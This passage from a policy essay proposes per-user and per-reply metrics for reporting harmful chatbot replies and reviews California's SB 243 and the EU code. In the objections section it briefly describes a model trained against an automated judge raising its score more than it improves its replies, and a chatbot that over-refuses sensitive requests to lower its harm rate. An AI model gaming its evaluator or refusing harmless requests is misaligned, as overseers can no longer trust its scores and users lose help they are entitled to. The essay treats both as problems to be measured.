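The failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured for ChatGPT are more informative, because they are absolute rates in live traffic and can be compared with a forecast. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing such forecasts and the later checks in system cards. But the rates are per reply, so they would be the same for Birch and Cedar.

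### Social media's rates per view

Social media companies have worked on a similar problem for longer. YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Meta publishes the "prevalence" of several kinds of banned content on Facebook and Instagram, also as a share of views. Both estimate these figures by having people label a sample of what users saw.

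The violative view rate, which is the share of views that are of banned content, is more informative than the number of posts a company removes. Removals can rise because there is more banned content or because the company has become better at finding it. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is the number of harmful replies per million replies.

Like the rate per reply, the rate per view doesn't show how violations are spread across users. But outsiders can judge for themselves whether public videos break the rules. They can't do this with private conversations, so they have to rely much more on a chatbot company's own labels.

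### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. From 1 July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with three items:

- the number of times in the previous calendar year that the operator referred a user to a crisis service
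- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office will publish data from these reports. In April, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) gave the same starting date. We infer from this date that the first reports should cover 2026.

A referral is usually the right response to someone in danger, so the number of referrals measures how often the safeguard worked and omits the cases when it should have worked but didn't. Suppose one operator's users express suicidal thoughts 10,000 times and it refers them 9,500 times. Another operator's users do so 50,000 times and it refers them 10,000 times. The second operator reports more referrals, but the two counts don't show that it missed 40,000 cases while the first missed 500.

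The law doesn't allow operators to add the missing information to their reports, which "shall include only the information listed". It requires them to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but the list doesn't include the results. We read the law as still allowing operators to publish a failure rate or the number of users elsewhere.

The July 2025 draft of the bill would have required more, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often a chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions. They would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the findings. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet objected that reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without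 reducing risk much. According to the Legislature's analysis of a later draft, the referral count had replaced both earlier counts, and the final law doesn't require audits.

The July draft would have counted how often chatbots brought up suicide, so it might have counted a question about suicidal thoughts in the same way as a reply that encouraged suicide. Asking a distressed person directly about such thoughts can be good practice. Anthropic lists it as an improvement that Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, did this more often than Mythos 5. A useful reporting law would need to define harmful replies by what they do, and it would need a denominator.

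Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess and document systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The chapter doesn't include a standard measure of the rate of harmful replies per message or per user. Incident reports can reveal new dangers quickly, but like lawsuits, they lack the total number of messages or users needed to calculate a rate.

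### Objections to per-user figures

Privacy is probably the most serious objection, because counting affected users means linking each person's conversations. Identifying users by random codes, adding noise to the totals and including only volunteers would reduce the privacy risk. Some linking already happens for safety reasons. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes a safeguard called "safety context", which brings together warning signs from separate conversations. A yearly count of affected users would still need new rules on storage and access.

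Companies also define harm differently, so differences between their rates might mostly reflect different definitions. OpenAI checks replies against its own policies, so a policy change can change the score even if the model stays the same. It warns that scores in older system cards generally aren't comparable with its latest ones. Anthropic similarly warns about comparing its multi-turn scores across types of harm.

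Clinicians disagree so much that requiring every company to use one definition might be premature. We suggest that companies instead run their judges on one shared set of transcripts and publish the results. If one company's judge flagged 60 of 1,000 transcripts and another's flagged 30, readers would know that the first judge was stricter and could be cautious about small differences between the companies' rates. This would work only if the shared transcripts resembled real conversations.

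Deployers can game any published target, but some of the candidate figures are especially easy to improve without making anyone safer. Suppose Cedar attracts 300,000 new users who send only a few messages each and receive no harmful replies, while the 200 people in crisis remain in as much danger as before. The share of users affected drops from 0.19% to 0.05%. The heavy users now make up only 0.5% of the total, so the user at the 99th percentile of exposure is a light user, and the reported risk at that percentile drops from 9.6% to zero (our calculations).

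Reporting risk within fixed bands of exposure solves this problem. The risk among users who receive more than 5,000 replies stays at 9.6% however many light users join. A company could also lower its rates of harmful replies by making the chatbot refuse anything sensitive, so it should publish the rate of unnecessary refusals. Anthropic already publishes this rate for its tests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% (± 0.06%) of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

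A company that trains its model to score well with one automated judge may raise the score more than it improves the replies. Freezing the judge before release doesn't prevent this, so people who had no part in the training should check the judge's verdicts.

Readers can easily underestimate the harm behind a small rate or overestimate a change in it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. A problem that affected only one in 10,000 of them would still affect more than 100,000 people. A rise from one observed failure to three may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 0.03 to 5.6 failures and from 0.6 to 8.8 (our calculations). Companies can prevent much of this confusion by publishing the number of people affected, the rate and its interval together.

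### A minimum set

We propose that a deployer report five figures every six months. Some extend what companies or researchers already do, but the combination is ours.

| Figure | Reported for | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies per million in live traffic, next to the forecast made before release | Each type of harm | Williams and colleagues propose publishing forecasts and checks |
| Share of users with at least one harmful reply in 180 days | Users with fewer than 1,000 replies, 1,000 to 5,000, and more than 5,000 | Our reasoning; OpenAI has published weekly user shares for signs of distress |
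| Share of users with three or more | The same three bands | Our reasoning |
| Both user shares again | Users under 18 and users with signs of a crisis | Our extension of the separate tests by OpenAI and by Mock and colleagues |
| Unnecessary refusals | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Anthropic's existing practice |

The company should also state how it defined harm, how often its judge missed harmful replies or flagged harmless ones, and which users or conversations it left out. We have omitted severity-weighted loss and conditional value at risk because readers would have to trust the company's choice of weights and tail cutoff. Both could still help a company choose between two models internally, where it can try several sets of weights.

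The share of users with three or more harmful replies does much of the same work and needs no weights. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 random heavy users at each of the two invented services and find every harmful reply. We calculate the most likely results, with approximate 95% intervals for the shares above zero:

| Share of heavy users | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one harmful reply | 8.6% (7.0% to 10.5%) | 9.6% (7.9% to 11.6%) |
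| Three or more | 0% (upper bound 0.3%) | 6.5% (5.1% to 8.2%) |

Readers couldn't use the first row to tell the services apart, because the intervals overlap almost completely. They could use the second row, even if neither company knew which of its users were in crisis. The second row still can't replace the first, because the number three is somewhat arbitrary and a single reply about a suicide method can contribute to a death.

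The intervals treat each user as one observation and cover only the error from auditing a sample of users, so the company should also show how the result would change if its judge had missed, say, half of the harmful replies.

Even a company that reports zero failures should print the 95% upper bound on its failure rate next to the zero. For no failures in 200,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count when they compare rates, so that a zero doesn't produce an infinite ratio. Here, that adjustment gives about 0.25 per 100,000, one-sixth of the upper bound (both rates are our calculations).
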